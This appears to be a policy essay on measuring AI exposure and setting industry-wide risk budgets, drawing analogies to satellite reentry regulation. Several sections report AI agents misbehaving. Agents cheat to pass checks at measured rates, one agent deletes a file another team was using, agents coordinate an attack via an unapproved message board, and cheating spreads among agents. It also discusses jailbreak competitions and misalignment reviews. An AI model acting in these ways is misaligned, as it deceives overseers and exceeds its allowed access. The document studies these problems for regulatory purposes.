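
Suppose one popular model shares the market with fifty obscure ones. The obscure models fail ten times as often per run, and each failure injures one person.

| | Popular model | Each obscure model | All fifty obscure models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per year | 10 billion | 1 million | 50 million |
| Failure rate per run | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
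| Expected injuries per year | 100 | 0.1 | 5 |

The popular model causes about 95 per cent of the injuries, although it has the lowest failure rate of the 51. A limit of one failure per 50 million runs would ban all 50 obscure models and allow the popular one. The ban would prevent five injuries a year, while a 10 per cent cut in the popular model's failure rate would prevent ten.

The result assumes that all failures are equally bad. If the obscure models have no safeguards against helping with weapons, and their failures do 1,000 times as much harm on average, they account for 5,000 units of harm and the popular model for 100. A regulator therefore needs some idea of all three quantities, and the quality of the evidence varies greatly among them.

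### Models

Some rules count models by the computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued shortly before leaving office, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed these thresholds. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training models for release, and that developers would divide that share between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

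| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Training runs keep growing while the thresholds stay fixed, so more models cross them each year than the year before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, concludes from its own forecast that regulators will have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold. A threshold that moved with the largest training run would give a steadier count. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of that run.

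The current number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP is uncertain. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed ones, but this count is so close to the April 2025 figure that it probably misses many recent releases. When developers don't disclose enough about training, Epoch AI has to infer the computation from a model's test scores.

New models are now released within days of each other. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It contains reports on 78 models, and the five newest are dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Two of those five, on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, have the same date, and a regulator would have to decide whether such variants count as one model or two.

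Kumar and Manning also leave out models that other companies have modified, so the number of distinct systems could be much higher than they forecast. One name can also cover several versions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 about two months after the version it replaced. On a set of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, automated graders judged 92 per cent of the new version's responses acceptable, compared with 27 per cent for the old one. A regulator who had tested only the August version would have learned little about the model people were using in October, so each version needs its own term in the exposure formula.

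### Users

Companies publish user numbers more often than any other measure of exposure. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. According to CTV News, ChatGPT had reached 900 million in late February.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same shares applied to 1.2 billion users, that would be 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week.

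These numbers measure exposure, not harm. Most of these people would presumably have been in crisis even if they hadn't used ChatGPT, and some may have got useful help from it. The harm depends on how often the model responds badly and what happens next. If it responded badly to 1 in 1,000 of the 1.8 million people, that would be 1,800 people a week.

The estimates are also sensitive to small errors because the signs are so rare. OpenAI warns that its detection system flags some conversations wrongly. If it wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of all users, that would be 600,000 people, or a third of the 1.8 million.

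OpenAI also reports that about 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. This is a smaller share than for users, even though the definition for messages is broader. People are probably a better unit than messages for this kind of harm, because a conversation can go wrong gradually over many messages. Treating each reply as a separate chance of failure would misdescribe the danger.

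User numbers and failure rates can move in opposite directions. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and the updated model had cut the rate of inadequate responses about self-harm and suicide by 65 per cent. OpenAI (2025) had reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at that year's developer conference, so the number of users has since grown by about half. If nothing else had changed, the number of inadequate responses would be

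0.35 × 1.5 ≈ 0.53

times its earlier level. The improvement would outweigh the growth until the number of users reached almost three times its 2025 level.

### Runs

User numbers are a poor guide to automated work, because one customer can run thousands of agents. OpenAI announced in 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about 12 per cent more than at the 2025 conference. Over the same period, automated use through its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models, grew by 150 per cent, from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute.

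Tokens can't be converted directly into runs. Fifteen billion tokens a minute is 21.6 trillion a day, which would be about 2 billion runs if each used 10,000 tokens, or about 22 million if each used a million. Longer runs may also give an agent more opportunities to do damage, so a count of runs should account for their length.

The failure rate is even harder to estimate. If a developer tries 1,000 prompts and sees no failures, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, because the developer would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing none at that rate. That rate would produce 3 million failures over a billion runs.

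Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to get more information from a small test. Instead of recording only whether a prompt produced a dangerous answer, they estimate the probability that it would. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still work once in 10,000 tries. They then take the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and measure how quickly the probability rises towards the top of the ranking. If p is the probability for the most dangerous of n prompts, they find that approximately

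log(1/p) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the test results. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks log(1/p) by the same proportion. In the following invented example, it shrinks by a quarter each time.

| Number of prompts | log₁₀(1/p) | Probability for the most dangerous prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
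| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | about 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | about 1 in 50 | Forecast |

A developer can also use the forecast probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one dangerous answer across all the prompts. The calculation uses the standard formula for independent events, with a different probability for each prompt.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of cases. When they used 1,000 test prompts to forecast the chance of at least one dangerous answer, the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method.

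Such forecasts can warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear after release, but they are too rough to check compliance with a strict numerical limit, especially compared with the uncertainty of a factor of two or three that Pardini and Anselmo give for their casualty estimates. The method also assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the test, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. The experiments extended to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion runs is a millionfold increase.

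### Measured rates of cheating

Gray Swan has measured a failure rate per run for AI agents. It tested them for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task or pass a check, and averaged the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

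GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, the worst result. If these rates held in ordinary use and people ran GPT-6.2 Astra about 80 times as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two models would cheat about the same number of times.

But multiplying these rates by the number of runs in the world would not give a reliable total, because the 25 scenarios are not a random sample of what people ask agents to do. Suppose a model cheats in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Its average on the test is 0.8 per cent, but its rate in real use would be 2 per cent if tasks like that one made up a tenth of use, and 0.02 per cent if they made up a thousandth. The test is also small, so its estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

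*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1 per cent of successful attempts at a cybersecurity benchmark. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found it in 3.4 per cent of successful attempts and in 0.3 per cent of all logs. The audits covered different sets of runs, and the last figure has a different denominator, but a regulator who relied on one of them could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The strictest warning against cheating reduced the rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, so two customers who give the same model different instructions may face quite different risks.

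### Open weights, internal use and groups of agents

A satellite's risk to people on the ground ends when it lands, but the risk from a model with open weights can continue indefinitely. Anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model without the developer. A company can withdraw or correct a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but it can't recall or repair copies that other people hold. The exposure therefore accumulates, like debris in an orbit too high for atmospheric drag to clear.

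How fast it builds up depends on how quickly people abandon old models. Suppose developers release ten open-weight models a year, and each gets a billion runs in its first year. If people keep a share r of that use from each year to the next, the yearly total eventually reaches

10 billion ÷ (1 − r).

The total is 20 billion runs if use halves every year, and 100 billion if it falls by only a tenth a year. If the developers had instead kept the models on their own computers and withdrawn each after a year, the total would stay at 10 billion.

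For deliberate misuse, the number of runs matters less than which models remain available. After ten years, an attacker would have 100 models to choose from and could pick the most helpful one, even if hardly anyone else still used it.

AI exposure also begins before release. A satellite poses no reentry risk until it is launched, but a developer may run a new model many times for research, coding and testing before releasing it. A rule that starts counting on the release date misses these runs. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models for this reason, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at its Critical level.

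Copies of one model can also act together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI agents coordinated an attack through an unapproved message board.

Agents can affect each other's behaviour even without a common plan. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had seen no earlier submissions. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection, because 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat.

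In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. At 2 per cent throughout, about five agents in a network would cheat. If half of them had a cheating neighbour, the expected number would be

128 × 44% + 128 × 2% ≈ 59.

The failure rate f in the exposure formula then depends on what other agents are doing, so it is no longer a fixed property of the model. Vaid's tasks gave agents an opportunity to cheat, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary work. The comparison between agents with and without cheating neighbours is still good evidence that tests of single agents can greatly understate the risk from a group.

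### Which count suits which risk

The best unit depends on how the harm comes about.

| Risk | Most useful count | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people in conversation | Users | How vulnerable they are and how long they talk |
| Mistakes and cheating by agents | Runs | Length, type of task and the agent's access to other systems |
| Deliberate misuse | Capable attackers | The most helpful models they can obtain, including old open-weight ones |
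| Loss of control | Separately trained models, including internal ones | The number of copies and whether they can communicate |

The number of ordinary users is a poor measure of misuse risk, and even the number of attempts can be misleading. In Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to try to break models' safeguards, an average of over 1,200 each. The attempts succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time, but only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. If every message had an independent 2.8 per cent chance of success, anyone who sent 200 would almost certainly succeed at least once. So either most participants gave up early or a minority had far more skill. In both cases, the danger depends more on the number of persistent, skilled attackers than on the total number of people with access.

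For loss of control, multiplying by runs can greatly exaggerate the risk, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw, if present, has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each run. After N runs, the probability of a catastrophe is

1% × (1 − 0.999999ᴺ).

The probability of a catastrophe is 0.63 per cent after a million runs and almost 1 per cent after ten million. Another billion runs would add almost nothing, whereas multiplying the average risk per run by a billion would give ten catastrophes. Once a model is in heavy use, counting separately trained models is more informative than counting runs, although models from different developers may also share flaws.

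### The data that outsiders lack

Outsiders can roughly count models and read companies' totals for users and tokens. To estimate expected harm, they would also need the number of runs for each model and version, broken down by type of task, and failure rates from real use.

Public lists of incidents don't supply those rates. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. The rate would be one in a million if they came from 44 million runs, or one in a billion if they came from 44 billion. Many other incidents probably went unnoticed or unreported, which would make the true rate higher.

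A larger collection, *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gives some idea of the harm per failure. Of its 3,607 user reports, 79 per cent were rated negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent severe. But nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them. People may also be more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small annoyance, so the share of severe cases among all failures could be much lower.

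Information about internal use depends largely on what companies choose to share. Platformer notes that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail about its agents' attack, and that it voluntarily let outside researchers investigate. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. Logs would help most if companies also recorded the total number of runs.

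For open-weight models, even the developer doesn't know the total number of runs. Companies that rent out computing power could report how often customers run each model on their machines, but runs on privately owned computers would still go uncounted.

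## Could AI releases be held to a limit on total risk?

A limit on the total risk from AI models would be simple to calculate but very hard to enforce. A regulator would decide how much harm to accept in a year and divide that amount among the models, as it could for satellites. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan to do this across competing developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists the build-up of risk across the whole industry as an unsolved problem. The greatest difficulty is that estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of ten or more, although parts of such a plan could work without precise estimates.

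### Six steps to a risk budget

Suppose for the moment that one regulator has authority over every developer. It could set a risk budget as follows.

1. Name the harm. The regulator might choose a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. It should count all use over a whole year, because the same system can seem safe or dangerous depending on how one defines the event, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. If one conversation in a billion led to a disaster, any single conversation would look safe, but two billion conversations would make a disaster 86 per cent likely.
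2. Set a yearly total and a baseline that doesn't move. For example, all AI models together may raise the yearly chance of such an attack by at most 1 in 1,000 above its level with the tools available in 2021.
3. Forecast exposure. For misuse, this means estimating how many models will be in use and how many capable attackers will try to exploit them.
4. Keep a reserve for unexpected releases and underestimated risks. The EU's code of practice already asks developers to include a safety margin in their own thresholds, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out.
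5. Divide the rest among the models.
6. Revise the shares every year, and sooner if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

If the regulator expects ten models, keeps no reserve and assumes that the risks simply add up, each model may contribute

0.001 / 10 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000 a year. With fifty models, the share falls to 1 in 50,000. If the regulator holds back a fifth of the total, the shares are 1 in 12,500 for ten models and 1 in 62,500 for fifty. A reserve of that size helps only with small forecasting errors. If the regulator planned for ten models at 1 in 12,500 each, it would have room for two more. If forty more arrived, it would have to cut the shares of models that people were already using.

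The risk budget has to cover every model in use, including those from earlier years. If developers release ten models a year and withdraw none, twenty will be in use by the end of the second year, and each model's share of the budget must be cut in half. A developer can make room for a new model by withdrawing an old one, unless it has published the old model's weights. An open-weight model takes up part of the budget for as long as people keep using it.

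### Adjusting for overlap

Simple division is too strict when risks overlap, as misuse risks often do. Let r be the risk from each of n similar models, and let a be the share of each further model's risk that is new. Then

total risk ≈ r × [1 + a × (n − 1)].

The limit per model is the total divided by the expression in square brackets. The results below assume a total of 1 in 1,000 a year and no reserve.

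| Share of each further model's risk that is new | Limit for each of ten models | Limit for each of fifty models |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no overlap) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 10,800 |
| 0% (complete overlap) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With 20 per cent, each of the fifty models may have more than four times the risk that simple division allows. But if the regulator assumes 20 per cent and the risks don't overlap at all, the fifty models will exceed the limit on total risk by the same factor. If attackers can do more with several models together than with each separately, the share can exceed 100 per cent, and simple division is too lenient. A cautious regulator would start from simple division and allow more only when developers provide evidence of overlap.

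A later model should have to meet the limit on its own, even if its risk overlaps with the first model's and adds nothing to the total. Otherwise, withdrawing the first model would no longer reduce the risk.

### Who gets which share?

Existing proposals for AI risk budgets divide the risk within one company or one system. Campos and colleagues, in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), suggest that a developer treat the risk it is willing to accept as a budget to divide among capabilities. A company that wants to improve its model's coding, for example, could assign more of the budget to cyber misuse. *CENTRY* (2026) divides a budget among the datasets, hardware and models that make up one AI system. It warns that one component can exceed its share while the total stays within the budget, because another uses less than its share. The same could happen among developers if a regulator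 checked only their total risk.

The simplest way to divide a risk budget among developers would be to give every model an equal share, but a company could then get ten shares by releasing ten versions of one model. Giving every developer an equal share would prevent this, but a small start-up would get the same allowance as a company with a billion users.

Dividing the risk budget in proportion to use would suit accidents, which become more likely as the number of users or runs grows. If one model had 90 per cent of all use and nine others split the rest equally, the large one would get a limit of about 1 in 1,100 and each small one 1 in 90,000. But a new company with no users would get nothing, so early entrants would keep their advantage. The regulator could reserve part of the budget for newcomers. Dividing by use makes little sense for deliberate misuse, because ordinary customers contribute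 almost nothing to the danger.

Tradable shares would let developers decide among themselves who reduces risk. Suppose the regulator issues 100 permits, each for a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. Company A holds 20 and can halve its risk for $10 million. Company B must either buy ten more permits or spend $50 million on safeguards. If A halves its risk and sells ten permits to B for $30 million, both companies gain and the total permitted risk stays the same. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites the success of similar permits in reducing air pollution at low cost, but it proposes tradable allowances to make AI more efficient, not to limit harm.

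Trading works for pollution because inspectors can measure what comes out of a chimney, but nobody can measure the yearly risk from an AI model that way. Company A could earn the same $30 million by lowering its estimate from 20 permits to 10 without making its model any safer, so trading would strengthen the incentive to report low figures.

Any of these methods could also block a valuable model. Suppose ten models use up the risk budget, and an eleventh would save 100,000 lives by speeding up medical research. If it adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, it would cause one expected death, and refusing it would be absurd. If the attack could kill all eight billion people on Earth, the same chance would mean 800,000 expected deaths. A budget is therefore easiest to defend for the worst harms. For smaller harms, the regulator should be able to raise the limit when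 the benefits clearly justify it. That comparison would be rough, and Ziosi and colleagues regard cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty.

A more basic problem is that no regulator has authority over every developer. Suppose a regulator controls eight of ten models, and the two outside its control each have a risk of 3 in 10,000. Those two use up 6 in 10,000 of the total, leaving 4 in 10,000 for the other eight, or 1 in 20,000 each. If a single outside model had a risk of 1 in 1,000, the regulator would have to ban every model it controlled or abandon the limit. Enforcing the limit would then penalise careful companies for the behaviour of a reckless one. Anthropic feared this outcome when it dropped its implied promise to pause.

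### Are the estimates good enough?

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues preferred risk thresholds in principle but thought risk estimates were too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. The same objection applies to a limit on total risk. They also noted that a company that wants to release a model has a reason to report a low estimate, and that it is unclear what baseline to use when reckless competitors have already raised the risk. They thought thresholds could be used more directly if estimates improved.

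Since then, researchers have developed more detailed methods. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each kind, they calculated

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by 50 per cent, the expected damage rises to about $51 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.06. Errors in the estimates also multiply, so if each factor is estimated at twice its true value, the result is 16 times too high.

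Murray and colleagues first estimated the factors for attacks made without AI, using reports of past attacks and expert review. They split the chance of success into a probability for each step an attacker has to complete, such as getting into a network and then gaining more privileges within it. Each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, so multiplying them gives the chance of a successful attack.

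The researchers then estimated how AI would change each factor. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts considered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. They estimated each factor assuming that attackers had a model able to solve a particular test problem, discussed their answers, and estimated again. This took weeks or months for a single scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. Finally, a computer drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible damage.

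Access to the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, partly because the language model gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. For the ransomware scenario, which both the experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Multiplied together, these differences could put the two sets of estimates of how much AI raised the total risk more than a factor of ten apart. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

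Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The estimates also go out of date quickly, since they describe the AI of October 2025, and OpenAI announced its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity less than a year later. Their risk model is more useful for finding why experts disagree. If two experts' estimates of the total differ tenfold, the risk model can show whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about the damage from each successful attack.

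Agreement had not improved by September 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on which methods count as the state of the art, although the EU's code requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods. The paper compares two leading approaches, one that estimates the risk of particular scenarios and one that uses networks of linked probabilities to set thresholds. It leaves open who should build the risk models and who should check them.

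### Can AI borrow methods from aviation and nuclear power?

At the 2025 AI Action Summit, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute brought AI companies and researchers together with representatives of the aviation and nuclear industries. The main warning in their account, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, is to be careful about comparing AI with those industries. Frontier models are new, change constantly and have a short record of incidents. They are also general-purpose, so it is hard to list everything that could go wrong. Some participants replied that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

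That reply is partly persuasive. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of these methods to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Analysts worked backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and forwards from a fault to its possible outcomes. They could do this without a long record of meltdowns because engineers knew a reactor's parts and how they could fail. As Jackson and colleagues note, nobody can list the failures of a general-purpose AI system in this way. The newness of AI does not by itself rule out numerical limits, but the lack of a complete list of failures is a serious objection to them.

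Experiments can still reduce the uncertainty in some of the estimates. Frontier models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but these tests don't measure hands-on laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). AI help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

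This is better evidence than a written test, and it suggests that mid-2025 models didn't greatly increase a novice's chance of success. But it can't rule out a smaller effect. If 5 per cent of novices would succeed without AI and 10 per cent with it, a trial with about 76 people in each of two groups would miss that difference about four times out of five. Developers have since released much stronger models. Besides the novice's chance of success, a misuse estimate also depends on how many people try, whether they can get the materials and how many people an attack would kill.

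Risk estimates for falling satellites are more reliable, since Pardini and Anselmo's figures for past reentries are uncertain only by a factor of two or three. Disagreements about new designs can be far larger, as with Starlink. Engineers can investigate those disagreements by testing parts or looking for debris on the ground, but no laboratory test can show how many people will attempt a biological attack next year.

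The size of the uncertainty affects who has to prove what. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 and a developer estimates its model's risk at 1 in 20,000, but the true value could be ten times higher or lower. The risk would be five times the limit at the upper end (1 in 2,000) and well below it at the lower end (1 in 200,000). *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes how a regulator can use an upper bound out of caution or a lower bound to avoid unnecessary requirements. With tenfold uncertainty, that choice matters more than the estimate. With the factor of three typical of past reentries, the upper end would be only 1.5 times the limit.

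### Who would check the figures?

Companies would have strong reasons to choose the lower end. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the 166 experts who responded generally agreed that AI companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. They also agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone.

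In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that AI companies list the risks they can identify instead of estimating the total because an honest total would discourage investors and alarm politicians. They want companies to publish numbers, even if these are guesses, and to include the risks nobody has thought of. They think the most likely result of building superintelligent AI is disaster, so they expect an honest total to be very high. Even if they are wrong about that, an estimate that omits unknown risks will be too low. Publishing guesses would at least let outsiders criticise the assumptions, although a regulator couldn't safely add up guesses from companies that want to stay under the limit.

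Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 shows how much outsiders can currently check. The report covers several models together and considers three dangers: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR, the independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because its safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's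 methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A "low" rating that depends on limited capability may not last long, since each new generation of models is more capable. The rating also can't be counted toward a limit on total risk. If one company uses "low" for any risk under 1 in 100 and another uses it for any risk under 1 in 10,000, nobody can add their ratings together.

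Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions and the conclusions didn't change.

METR had more access for its next assessment, which covered automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other developers from using the information to speed up their own work. That may be the real reason, but readers have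 to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on METR as a check on Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared outside evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Still, METR's published criticisms show that an evaluator without formal power can contradict a company in public.

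### What could work without precise numbers?

Parts of a risk budget don't depend on exact probabilities. A regulator could keep the fixed baseline and have researchers measure change against it every year. They could run a trial like Hong and colleagues', in which one group of novices works without AI and another may use any public model, including several at once. The difference between the groups would show the combined effect of all the models on novices' skills. Nobody would need to estimate how much the models overlap, and new releases couldn't shift the baseline. The trials would have to be larger than the 2025 trial to detect moderate effects, and they would cover only tasks that are safe enough to test.

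For misuse, regulators could also rank models instead of estimating their risks. A rule might forbid the release of any model that, after allowing for safeguards, gives attackers more help than every model already available. Testers would only need to establish which model was the most dangerous. But the rule would also need the fixed baseline, because otherwise one reckless release would raise the permitted level for everyone else.

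Regular reviews could cover several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed the danger from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over the same month. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR considers periodic reviews of a whole company more promising than judging a single model at release. Periodic reviews can include internal models and old ones still in use, and a reviewer who sees all four companies can notice when several share a weakness.

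A fuller review would also cover the misuse of public models, including open-weight ones. Even if reviewers couldn't put a number on the total risk, they could report whether it had risen since the previous review and which models contributed most. For the review to limit risk, regulators would have to decide beforehand what happens after a bad result. For example, they could bar companies from releasing more capable models until the problem is fixed. Without such a rule, a company could explain away each warning.

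The reviewers would also need rights that METR doesn't have now. They would need to see the evidence without redactions, publish their conclusions without a veto, and keep their access if a company disliked the results. Confidential details could go to a regulator instead of the public. A government could make this kind of review a condition of selling models in its market, much as the FCC requires debris information from foreign satellite operators. The reviews could begin without a worldwide authority, but developers that stayed out of the market and published their weights would escape them, and attackers could still use those developers' models.
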